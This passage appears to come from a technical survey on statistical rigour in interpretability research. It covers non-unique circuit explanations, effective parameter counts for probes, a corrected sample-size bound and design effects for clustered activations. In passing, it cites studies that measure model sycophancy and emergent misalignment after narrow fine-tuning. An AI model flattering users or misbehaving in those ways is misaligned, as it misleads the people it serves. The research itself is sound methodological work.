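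The number of rivals grew quickly with network size. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal matches rose from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

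Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but increased the total number of circuit explanations from 107,000 to 285,000. Random networks that happened to compute a gate without training also had several explanations.

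Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had at most three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Rival explanations in language models

It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models, which are too large for a complete search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that implement the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If the circuits are interchangeable, choosing the wrong one may do little harm. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different reasonable analyses led to circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset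 of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The best evidence that a circuit can be unique comes from *Same behavior, different mechanism* by He, Wu and colleagues (2026). They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers copied the activations of a set of attention heads from one prompt into another, and counted the set as sufficient if the model then gave the first prompt's answer often enough.

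For each model they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. They also tested each of the 144 heads individually and every pair of them. Exactly one pair was sufficient in each of the five models, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. These counts depended partly on the required success rate. At 95%, some of the five models needed three heads. The result concerns which heads carry the answer, not what algorithm they implement.

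He and colleagues also calculate how much data it takes to rule out rivals. They define $D^*$ as the average information per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a method that is sure to confirm a true claim, and has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting a false one, needs on average at least

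$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, that is about 300. For a claim that some set of at most $k$ heads is sufficient, $D^*$ shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

The choice of what to measure can therefore matter more than the number of measurements. He and colleagues built a recurrent network, which has feedback between its units, and a simple chain without feedback that produces the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

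### Simplicity, usefulness and exploratory work

Some researchers would choose the simplest of the rival explanations. In the two-pathway example, this rule would eliminate the only circuit that answers all five questions. It also wouldn't determine which of the other two to keep, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node. Simplicity did single out one pair of heads in He and colleagues' five models, but they knew that only because they had checked all the other pairs.

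Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect good explanations with compression, though they note that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it. They believe that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They require a faithful explanation to match the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs. In terms of $\mu$, this adds questions about every layer, which would rule out many rivals but might not always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues point out, for example, that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.

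Others think that an explanation only has to be useful, so having several doesn't matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly agrees, since it holds that no single explanation is correct for every purpose, but usefulness depends on which questions an explanation answers well. Any of the three tied circuits can predict the two-pathway network's normal output, but they aren't all reliable guides to stopping it from ever outputting 1. The circuit with only $A$ implies that disabling $A$ is enough, when the network would still output 1 through $B$. The intended use should therefore determine $\mu$, and rival explanations matter if they disagree about any question that the use depends on.

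Another objection is that exploratory work shouldn't have to rule out rival explanations. This seems right when the aim is to find hypotheses, since a researcher who had to rule out every rival before looking at a network would never start. But a researcher who claims to have found how the network works does need to rule out rivals, and needs fresh data to do so if the hypothesis came from the exploration. He et al. show that such testing is practical for narrow claims. Before testing, they registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, along with the expected number of interventions. They confirmed 220, and for 89% the number of interventions was within the predicted range.

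## Which parameter count predicts overfitting in a probe

People who want small probes and people who want the best predictor disagree about whether a probe's nominal parameter count matters. Cover's theorem suggests that it does, since a linear probe of width 4,096 can usually fit 8,000 random labels, while one of width 400 almost never can. But double descent shows that a probe with far more parameters than observations can predict better than one with about as many parameters as observations. The nominal count can't explain both results, so statisticians have looked for counts that measure how a fitting procedure uses its parameters.

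### Effective parameters in a penalised probe

Suppose that each label is a fixed function of the activation plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The effective parameter count, which statisticians also call the degrees of freedom, is

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i).$$

The covariance measures how far the prediction for a prompt follows the noise in that prompt's own label. A probe that always predicts the same number has a count of zero, and one that reproduces every training label has a count of $n$. The definition is useful because it gives the expected amount of overfitting. If the same prompts received fresh labels, the probe's average squared error on them would exceed its training error by

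$$\frac{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}}{n}.$$

For an ordinary linear fit with $d$ weights and at least $d$ prompts, the effective count is $d$. The two counts differ for *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of $n\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors. Along each principal direction of the activations, the penalty multiplies the ordinary fit by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations in that direction (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). Adding up these factors gives

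$$\mathrm{df}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

A direction with much more variance than $\alpha$ counts as almost one parameter, and a direction with much less counts as almost none. (A constant term adds one more.)

If 4,096 directions have variances $\lambda_i = 1/i$ and the penalty is $\alpha = 0.01$, direction $i$ counts as $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \alpha) = 100/(100+i)$ of a parameter. The first direction counts as 0.99, the hundredth as 0.5 and the last as 0.02, for a total of about 373 parameters.

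| Penalty $\alpha$ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 |
| 0.0001 | 3,433 |
| 0.001 | 1,628 |
| 0.01 | 373 |
| 0.1 | 60 |
| 1 | 8 |

With 5,000 prompts, the expected gap between error on fresh labels and training error is $1.64\sigma^2$ without a penalty and $0.15\sigma^2$ at $\alpha = 0.01$. The probe has 4,096 weights in both cases.

The ridge count depends only on the penalty and on how the variance of the activations is distributed, so a researcher can compute it before seeing any labels. If the same total variance were spread equally over all 4,096 directions, the count at $\alpha = 0.01$ would be about 731. The count also can't exceed the number of prompts $n$, because $n$ activations vary in at most $n$ directions.

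A low effective count doesn't guarantee a low error, since the penalty also shrinks any real signal. If the label depended mainly on the last few hundred directions, a probe with 373 effective parameters would hardly overfit but would miss almost all of the signal.

Most probes use logistic regression instead of squared error. The same formula then holds approximately if we weight each prompt by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the probe gives to one of the labels. Prompts that the probe classifies with near certainty have almost no weight, so the count depends on the labels too.

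### Probes that choose their inputs

The *lasso* penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. In 2007, Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani proved that the number of non-zero weights is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's effective parameter count. Using the labels to choose which weights to keep gives the lasso extra freedom to fit the data, but it also shrinks the weights it keeps, which exactly offsets that freedom.

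Methods that choose weights without shrinking them don't have this advantage. Suppose the 4,096 inputs are uncorrelated, the labels are pure noise, and a researcher keeps only weights so large that noise would produce them 1% of the time. On average, this keeps 41 weights. If the researcher shrinks them as the lasso does, the effective count is 41. For weights kept at full size, each of the 4,096 candidates contributes

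$$\mathbb E\big[z^2\,\mathbf 1(|z|>t)\big] = 2t\,\varphi(t) + P(|z|>t) \approx 0.0745 + 0.01,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\varphi$ is its density and $t = 2.576$ is the cutoff. The total is about 346, more than eight times the number of weights in the final probe.

If a $k$-sparse probe fits the weights on its selected neurons without a penalty, its parameter count of $k+1$ also understates its freedom to fit the data.

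### Counting on new prompts

The gap in the ridge example is for fresh labels on the training prompts, but researchers usually test a probe on new prompts. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, proposed a count for this case. For many methods, including ridge regression, the prediction for a new activation $a_0$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i s_i(a_0)\,y_i$. Their count is

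$$p_0 = n\cdot\mathbb E_{a_0}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(a_0)^2\Big].$$

The count $p_0$ is 1 for a method that always predicts the average training label, because every $s_i$ is $1/n$, and $n$ for a method that copies the label of the most similar training prompt. Noise in the training labels adds $\sigma^2 p_0/n$ to the expected squared error on new prompts.

Minimum-norm probes on Gaussian activations of width 4,096, with equal variance in every direction, show how much the counts can differ.

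| Prompts | Nominal weights | Effective, training prompts | Effective, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 4,096 | 410 | 46 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| 4,000 | 4,096 | 4,000 | 168,000 |
| 4,200 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 167,000 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,194 |
| 40,960 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,551 |

Only the last column peaks where the error from noise peaks. Its values can be much larger than the number of weights because, near 4,096 prompts, small changes in the training labels cause large changes in the predictions on new prompts.

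Curth and colleagues applied this count to well-known examples of double descent that don't involve neural networks, such as decision trees and linear regression on random features. They argue that the usual plots increase one kind of complexity and then switch to another. With trees, the horizontal axis first represents the size of the tree and then the number of trees averaged. When they plotted error against their own count instead, the double descent curve became a traditional U-shaped curve.

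This is partly true by definition, since $p_0$ is the error from noise, rescaled. The count doesn't include error from missed signal. With 410 prompts, for example, the probe has only 46 effective parameters on new prompts, but it also misses 90% of the signal.

MLP probes need another approach, because their predictions aren't a fixed weighted sum of the labels and different weights can produce the same predictions. One candidate is the *local learning coefficient*, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. It measures how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. If the volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^c$, the coefficient is $c$. A model with $p$ well-determined parameters has $c = p/2$. A model that predicts $vwa$ from an input $a$ has two parameters, but its loss depends only on their product. If the right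 answer is always zero, its $c$ is $1/2$, as for a model with one parameter. The theory describes what happens with large amounts of data, so it may be a poor guide for a probe trained on a few hundred prompts.

### A worst-case bound on the number of prompts

The nominal parameter count matters more for worst-case guarantees. Zhu and colleagues use such a guarantee to recommend sizes for probing datasets, but they miscount the possible probes, which changes what the guarantee implies about large probes.

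The guarantee starts with a single probe chosen before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its accuracy on $n$ examples differs from its true accuracy by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. If training picks from a set of $|\mathcal F|$ possible probes, the chance that any of them is off by more than $t$ is at most $|\mathcal F|$ times as large. Set this chance to $\delta$ and solve for $t$. The accuracy of the best probe in the set can then exceed that of the trained probe by at most $2t$, because the data may flatter one and understate the other:

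$$2t = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues take $\delta = 10^{-8}$ and store each of the $D+1$ weights in 32 bits. Their mistake was to count $2^{32}\times(D+1)$ possible probes instead of $2^{32(D+1)}$. (For two weights with four possible values each, the same mistake would give 8 probes instead of 16.) At $D = 4{,}096$, the correction changes the margin as well as the number of examples:

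| | Using $2^{32}\times(D+1)$ | Using $2^{32(D+1)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert$ | 30.5 | 90,874 |
| Margin with 65,536 examples | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Examples for a margin of 0.05 | 40,000 | 73 million |

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so a margin of 1.67 says nothing about the probe.

The mistake also makes the nominal parameter count look almost irrelevant. At width 768, Zhu and colleagues compare a logistic probe with an MLP that has 15,401 parameters, about 20 times as many. They calculate that the MLP needs only 6% more examples than the logistic probe for the same margin, when by the correct count it needs 20 times as many.

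Using less precise weights doesn't remove this dependence. At one bit per weight, the bound for $D = 4{,}096$ still requires 2.3 million examples. Another approach treats probes with nearly equal weights as the same probe. A lemma in University of British Columbia lecture notes states that $(3R/\eta)^d$ points are enough to come within $\eta$ of every point in a $d$-dimensional set of radius $R$. The logarithm of that number is still proportional to $d$. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* similarly notes that, for computer models in general, the constants in classical bounds can be large when the dimension and machine precision are high.

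None of these numbers is a real requirement, because the bound must also hold for distributions of activations and labels that no language model would produce.

### What the power tests measured

Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations by simulating statistical power. For two setups, such as probes on two different language models, they simulated how often McNemar's test would find a significant difference between the setups' predictions on a test set, and they considered a power of 0.8 sufficient. The test set was always a quarter the size of the training set. The tasks included detecting two swapped words, predicting tense and predicting sentence length.

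| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | Training examples with enough power | Recommended training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a corrupted BERT, swapped words | 9–15 | 1,024 | 17,000–50,000 |
| BERT and GloVe word vectors, tense | 1–5 | 16,384 | 158,000–4.6 million |
| Logistic probe and MLP, sentence length | 2.5–5 | 12,288 | 40,000–148,000 |
| Logistic probe and MLP, swapped words | 0.7–2.2 | More than 65,536 | 0.8–7.8 million |

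The ranges come from pilot studies of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues set the margin to half the accuracy difference seen in the pilot, so a small change in that difference can greatly change the recommendation. For BERT and GloVe, one pilot found a difference of 3.6 points, which led to a recommendation of about 304,000 examples. A pilot four times as large found a difference of 0.9 points, which raised the recommendation to 4.6 million. Zhu and colleagues attribute such swings to poorly trained probes.

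In the first three comparisons, the recommendations were 3 to 280 times the size of a dataset that already had enough power. The tests therefore offer little support for the formula, because almost any large enough number would have passed. At this width, the corrected formula's recommendations would be about 350 times as large, and they would have passed too.

McNemar's test also depends heavily on the number of test examples, which grew in step with the number of training examples, so the results measure something other than overfitting. They are more useful as a guide to test set size. For example, 1,024 test examples were enough to distinguish GloVe vectors from copies with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, but a variance of 0.03 required 16,384.

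In the last comparison, even 16,384 test examples couldn't reliably distinguish the logistic probe from the MLP. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there may be no difference, and that the huge recommendations for this case are meaningless. The twentyfold difference in nominal parameters evidently had little effect on accuracy there.

### Choosing among layers and penalties

Researchers rarely train just one probe. They might try all 28 layers of a model with five penalties each, then report the best of the 140 results. Selecting the best result can overfit the test set even if no probe was trained on it.

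If the labels are coin tosses, a probe's accuracy on 200 test items averages 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 points. The largest of 140 independent draws from a Gaussian distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 140 independent settings would score about 59% on these random labels. A single setting chosen in advance would score that high less than 1% of the time.

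The 140 settings wouldn't be independent in practice, since neighbouring layers have similar activations and similar penalties produce similar probes. If they varied only as much as 10 independent settings, the best would score about 55%. Using 2,000 test items instead of 200 would reduce the 59% to 53%.

The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one set of held-out data and measure its accuracy on another. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) followed this procedure strictly. The experiment used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that had to choose between two routes through a small graph described in text. A probe then had to identify a state on the route the model had not chosen. Sion compared 136 settings (17 layers, two probe ranks and four penalties) on 77 pairs of matched graphs. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both graphs. The best setting scored 3.0%, close to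 the 2.8% expected from independent guesses among six candidates.

Sion then froze the probe and ran it once on 293 pairs that nobody had analysed. It scored 2.0%, while a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. Choosing a layer or penalty again after seeing these results would have made the test much less informative.

Choosing a setting from noisy scores can also hide a real signal. In a later experiment, Sion picked layer 56 using scores that were essentially at chance. A probe at that layer could identify a state on the chosen route 39.9% of the time, compared with 75.2% at layer 40.

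### Penalties when examples are scarce

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *RAPTOR*, that probes with the same nominal parameter count can overfit to different degrees. They trained probes on every layer of six language models, using six datasets on topics such as sarcasm and hate speech. Because the labelled activations are often nearly linearly separable, their method penalises large weights and uses validation data to choose the strength of the penalty separately for each layer.

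They compared this with a logistic probe that had a weak, fixed penalty, equivalent to the default in scikit-learn. They also tried a difference-of-means probe. All three probes are linear and have the same number of weights. Their accuracies here are averages over layers, datasets and models.

| Probe | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 81.9 |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 78.3 |
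| Difference of means | 74.7 |
| xRFM, a nonlinear method | 81.9 |

The difference-of-means probe did worst, although it has the least freedom to fit the labels. It resembles a linear probe under an extremely strong penalty, which pushes the weights towards the difference between the class averages. Tuning the penalty gives a probe more freedom where the data support it. The nonlinear method was more flexible but did almost no better than the tuned linear probe.

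Gao and colleagues' results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models also allow a rough test of the nominal count. The versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters have activations of width 2,048, 3,584 and 5,120. If the nominal count determined overfitting, the fixed penalty's disadvantage relative to the tuned one should have grown with width. Instead, it averaged 3.8, 3.9 and 3.5 points. Hate speech was an exception, where the gap grew from 2.2 to 5.3 to 7.7 points. But the larger models may also represent some properties more clearly, which would make overfitting less harmful and could hide an effect of width.

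The penalty affected the stability of the probe's direction as well as its accuracy. Gao and colleagues retrained each probe 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the non-test data each time, and measured the cosine similarity between the weight vectors. The median over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. These figures probably overstate how similar the directions would be on entirely new data, because any two runs shared about 80% of their examples. Even if test accuracy is high, this instability matters to a researcher who wants to add the direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

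Fewer parameters may not help much once a probe has a suitable penalty. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes on activations with probes on a few latents from a sparse dictionary, using 113 datasets and testing with scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted distributions. The dictionary might be expected to help most when data are scarce, because a probe on 16 latents has 17 parameters, while a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,585.

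Dictionary-based probes performed best on some datasets. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to select the best method for each dataset, including dictionary-based probes didn't consistently improve the results. One likely reason is that the ordinary probes already had penalties, so their effective parameter counts were much lower than their nominal ones. Choosing a few latents from thousands is also a form of fitting, so a small probe's effective count is higher than its size suggests. And the more methods there are to compare on a small validation set, the more chances there are to select the wrong one.

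Too few examples can also make a probe miss information that is present. Sion checked for this with *positive controls*, which are tasks that a working probe should be able to do, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where a high score is a sign of memorisation. The probe had to identify a state on the chosen route from 12 candidates, so guessing would score about 8%. Its accuracy was 39.4% with about 218 training graphs, 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852. With more data, it reached 88.6% on new families of graphs, above the required 80%.

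Someone who had stopped at 218 graphs might have concluded that the activations contained little information about the chosen route. Sion's first experiment shows how easily such a probe overfits. The probe had a width of 5,376 and a rank of 8, so its two weight matrices had about 86,000 parameters, and it was trained on 2,625 graphs. Similar probes for individual states scored 80–93% on the training data but only 24–31% on new families.

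The probe passed the positive control, but its accuracy in distinguishing two possible continuations of the unchosen route was 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The control makes this result more informative because it shows that the probe could decode related information from the same activations. But the unchosen continuation might take more examples to learn, and Sion treats the result as exploratory.

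Another of Sion's comparisons shows why matching nominal parameter counts can be misleading. A probe that used the activation just before the model's answer, along with activations for each candidate state, scored about 69% on matched pairs. A control with the same number of parameters but without the pre-answer activation scored 40.3%, so that activation seemed to add about 29 points. A linear control scored 57.1%, which reduced the apparent benefit to about 12 points.

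### An experiment that could separate the counts

For ridge regression with independent label noise, the formula for error on fresh labels is a theorem, so it doesn't need an experiment to confirm it. It is less clear how well effective parameter counts predict overfitting in logistic probes on real activations and new prompts.

Gao and colleagues tested the related prediction that accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to width. They varied the number of examples within each of 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared the probe's accuracy with a prediction based on their theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86, using the best result from a range of penalties. But the width stayed the same within each combination, so the correlation would look much the same if width had no effect.

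A better experiment would vary the nominal and effective counts separately on the same prompts. In the example with 4,096 directions, one probe could use all of them with a penalty that gives it 373 effective parameters, and another could use only the 373 directions with the most variance, without a penalty. The gap between training and held-out error should be similar for the two probes if the effective count predicts overfitting, and much larger for the first if the nominal count does.

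Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several widths and dataset sizes, with both real and random labels. They should fix the layers and penalties beforehand and keep related prompts on the same side of the split. The experiment could include MLP probes, even though no simple formula gives their effective parameter count. A researcher can estimate it by adding a little noise to the training labels, retraining the probe many times, and measuring how much each prediction changes with the noise in its own label.

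## How many independent measurements a set of activations contains

A set of 500 dialogues with 200 tokens each yields 100,000 activations at every layer, so one could count either the activations or the dialogues as observations. An effective parameter count of 373 is small compared with 100,000 observations but large compared with 500.

Tokens from the same dialogue share a topic and a style, and a transformer's attention layers copy information between them. Answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, and prompts built from the same template share most of their words. One member of such a group partly predicts the others, so each additional member adds less information than the first.

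If a researcher labels whole dialogues, for example by whether the user is asking for medical advice, 500 dialogues give 500 labels, however long they are. This can be hard to see from the training code. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes probes with two kinds of loss, one averaged over $N$ response tokens and the other over $N$ labelled sequences. If every token takes the label of its sequence, switching from sequences to tokens can make $N$ hundreds of times larger without adding any labels.

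Repeated tokens may not count as extra training examples. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) trained a simple model to map each symbol to another, using sequences that each repeated one symbol. With four sequences per symbol, the loss was 4.4455 whether each sequence had 1 position or 64. With the total fixed at 131,072 positions, the model reached 100% accuracy with 128 one-position sequences per symbol, but only 26.6% with two 64-position sequences per symbol. This result is more about training than information, because the mapping never changed and even a second sequence for the same symbol revealed nothing new. Real tokens also aren't exact copies of one another, so they do add some information, and how much depends on how strongly they are correlated.

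### The design effect

Suppose a researcher measures something at every token, such as whether a probe's prediction is correct, and wants its average. The data consist of $G$ clusters with $m$ observations each, so $n = Gm$. Every observation has variance $\sigma^2$, any two in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and different clusters are independent. The sum over one cluster then has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, which gives

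$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{G\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

With independent observations, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced in the 1960s for surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

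For 500 dialogues of 200 tokens with $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 199\times 0.1 = 20.9$, so the 100,000 activations count as about 4,800 independent observations. With $\rho = 0.5$, they count as about 1,000.

| Dialogues | Tokens in each | Activations | Effective size, $\rho=0.1$ | Effective size, $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2,632 | 909 |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 4,785 | 995 |
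| 500 | 400 | 200,000 | 4,890 | 998 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 9,569 | 1,990 |

Longer dialogues hardly help, because the effective size can't exceed $G/\rho$, which is 5,000 for $\rho = 0.1$. Doubling the number of dialogues doubles the effective size. (The table slightly understates the value of length, since distant tokens are usually less alike than neighbouring ones and $\rho$ is an average over all pairs.)

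The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains. A researcher who treated the 100,000 activations as independent at $\rho = 0.1$ would therefore report intervals 4.6 times too narrow. If clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable approximation for $m$.

How strongly measurements are correlated depends on the quantity being measured, so one dataset can have many effective sizes. For example, part of speech changes from word to word, while the language of a dialogue rarely changes. The estimated correlation also depends on how it is calculated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns against pooling items whose true labels differ. If a model judges each item several times and is nearly always right, it will accept almost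 all the correct items and almost none of the incorrect ones. Pooling them then makes its judgements of any one item look highly correlated, even if its few mistakes are independent. In that study, two reasoning models seemed to have much higher correlations than the others until the calculation treated correct and incorrect items separately.

Researchers can also skip $\rho$ and calculate a *clustered standard error* directly. For scores $s_i$ with average $\bar s$, it is

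$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2.$$

The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary standard error when scores within a cluster are unrelated, because their deviations from the average tend to cancel. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages.

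### Effective sizes in recent studies

The correction is often large. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from eight variants of Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The responses came from 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.171, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. Keough concludes that the study's confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. But the main findings held. A test that ranked the three generations of Gemini separately on each prompt still found a very clear difference.

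*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, found a similar design effect of 5.90. Its 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt, counted as 407. But it points out that the correction runs the wrong way for comparisons between models that all answered the same prompts. If a prompt's difficulty affects every model equally, it cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's score from another's. With one answer per model to each of $G$ prompts, the variance of the average difference is

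$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{G},$$

compared with $2\sigma^2/G$ if the two models had answered unrelated prompts. A higher correlation therefore makes such a comparison more precise. Keough's factor of 2.3 applies to average sycophancy scores, and probably overstates the problem for differences between generations.

A researcher can avoid overcounting by deciding what counts as one independent measurement before running any tests. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training a language model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf counted a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one measurement.

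| Set of measurements | Judged answers | Independent units |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accompanying a measurement of the first training step | 5,200 | 8 |
| Interventions on the model | 2,100 | 83 |
| Training on different numbers of topics | 670 | 52 |

Counting prompts instead of rows changed one of Nadaf's conclusions. An analysis of 195 rows seemed to show that an effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, because the smallest detectable effect was 0.335. But the rows came from only 75 prompts. If the extra rows added no information, the smallest detectable effect would be $0.335\times\sqrt{195/75}$, or 0.54, which is too large to support the claim. Nadaf therefore reports only that the test found no effect, without a limit on its size.

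Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, measured whether changes in a model's activations predict which parts of its reasoning trace the answer depends on. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out an answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, but they count each trace as a single observation and estimate the standard error of a correlation as $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

| Problems | Traces | Standard error |
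|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 352 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 72 | 0.118 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 11 | 0.301 |

Kolawole and Smith's own standard error suggests that MATH-500 is too small for claims about some individual layers, although they consider it large enough. In layers 7 to 13 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlations ranged from 0.038 to 0.112, all less than one standard error from zero. The strongest negative correlation, −0.254 at layer 23, was about two standard errors away. Counting each trace once may be too strict, because importance also varies within a trace. Resampling whole traces would give a better estimate of the error.

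Parts of a network can form clusters too. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared the average size of certain weights in attention heads that retrieve facts from earlier text with that in other heads. Heads in the same layer share inputs, so Bayram shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" only within each layer, 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled difference was as large as the real one. In LLaMA-2 the difference was 0.47 standard deviations, but the p-value was 0.43. In OLMo-2 a difference of 0.50 had a p-value of 0.0001. Shuffling within layers preserves differences between layers, so the LLaMA-2 difference probably reflects which layers contain retrieval heads more than the heads themselves.

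### From an average to a probe's weights

The design effect formula above applies to averages, such as a probe's held-out accuracy, but a probe's weights need a different calculation.

Take a linear probe with one input $a$, centred on zero, and errors $e$. The error in its fitted weight is $\sum a_ie_i/\sum a_i^2$. If the activations and errors are independent of each other, two products $a_ie_i$ from the same dialogue have correlation $\rho_a\rho_e$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_e$ are the correlations of the activations and the errors within a dialogue. The design effect for the weight is therefore

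$$1+(m-1)\rho_a\rho_e,$$

which economists call the Moulton factor. If $\rho_a = 0.2$ and $\rho_e = 0.5$, the product is 0.1, and the 100,000 activations again count as about 4,800 observations. For an input that never changes within a dialogue, $\rho_a = 1$ and the formula is the same as for an average.

With many weights, researchers need a whole matrix of variances and covariances. The usual *cluster-robust* estimate for an unpenalised linear fit is

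$$\hat V = (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}u_gu_g^\top\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}, \qquad u_g=\sum_{i\in g}a_i\hat e_i,$$

sometimes with a small correction factor. The rows of $X$ are the activations $a_i$, and $\hat e_i$ is the probe's error on token $i$. Each cluster contributes one vector $u_g$, and a matrix of the form $u_gu_g^\top$ has rank 1, so the sum can't have a rank above $G$. Least squares also makes the vectors $u_g$ add up to zero, which lowers the limit to $G-1$.

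At width 4,096, the 500 dialogues contain more than enough activations to fit every weight. But $\hat V$ has a rank of at most 499, so at least 3,597 independent combinations of weights have an estimated variance of exactly zero. $\hat V$ doesn't measure the uncertainty in these combinations, so the zeros don't mean they are known perfectly. A researcher also can't use $\hat V$ to test more than 499 weights together.

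The standard joint test becomes unreliable well before that limit. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that it rejects true hypotheses too often, and that the problem tends to get worse as the number of coefficients increases. A bootstrap designed for clusters can do much better. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that even a test of a single coefficient can have far fewer degrees of freedom than there are clusters if a few clusters have unusual inputs. If only 6 of the 500 dialogues were in French, a claim about a weight that matters only for French would depend almost entirely on those six.

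A probe with 4,096 weights can still predict well, but researchers are limited in what they can say about its weights, such as which neurons the probe needs.

### Observations and directions

The number of observations is separate from the number of directions in which the activations vary. A common measure of the latter is the *participation ratio*:

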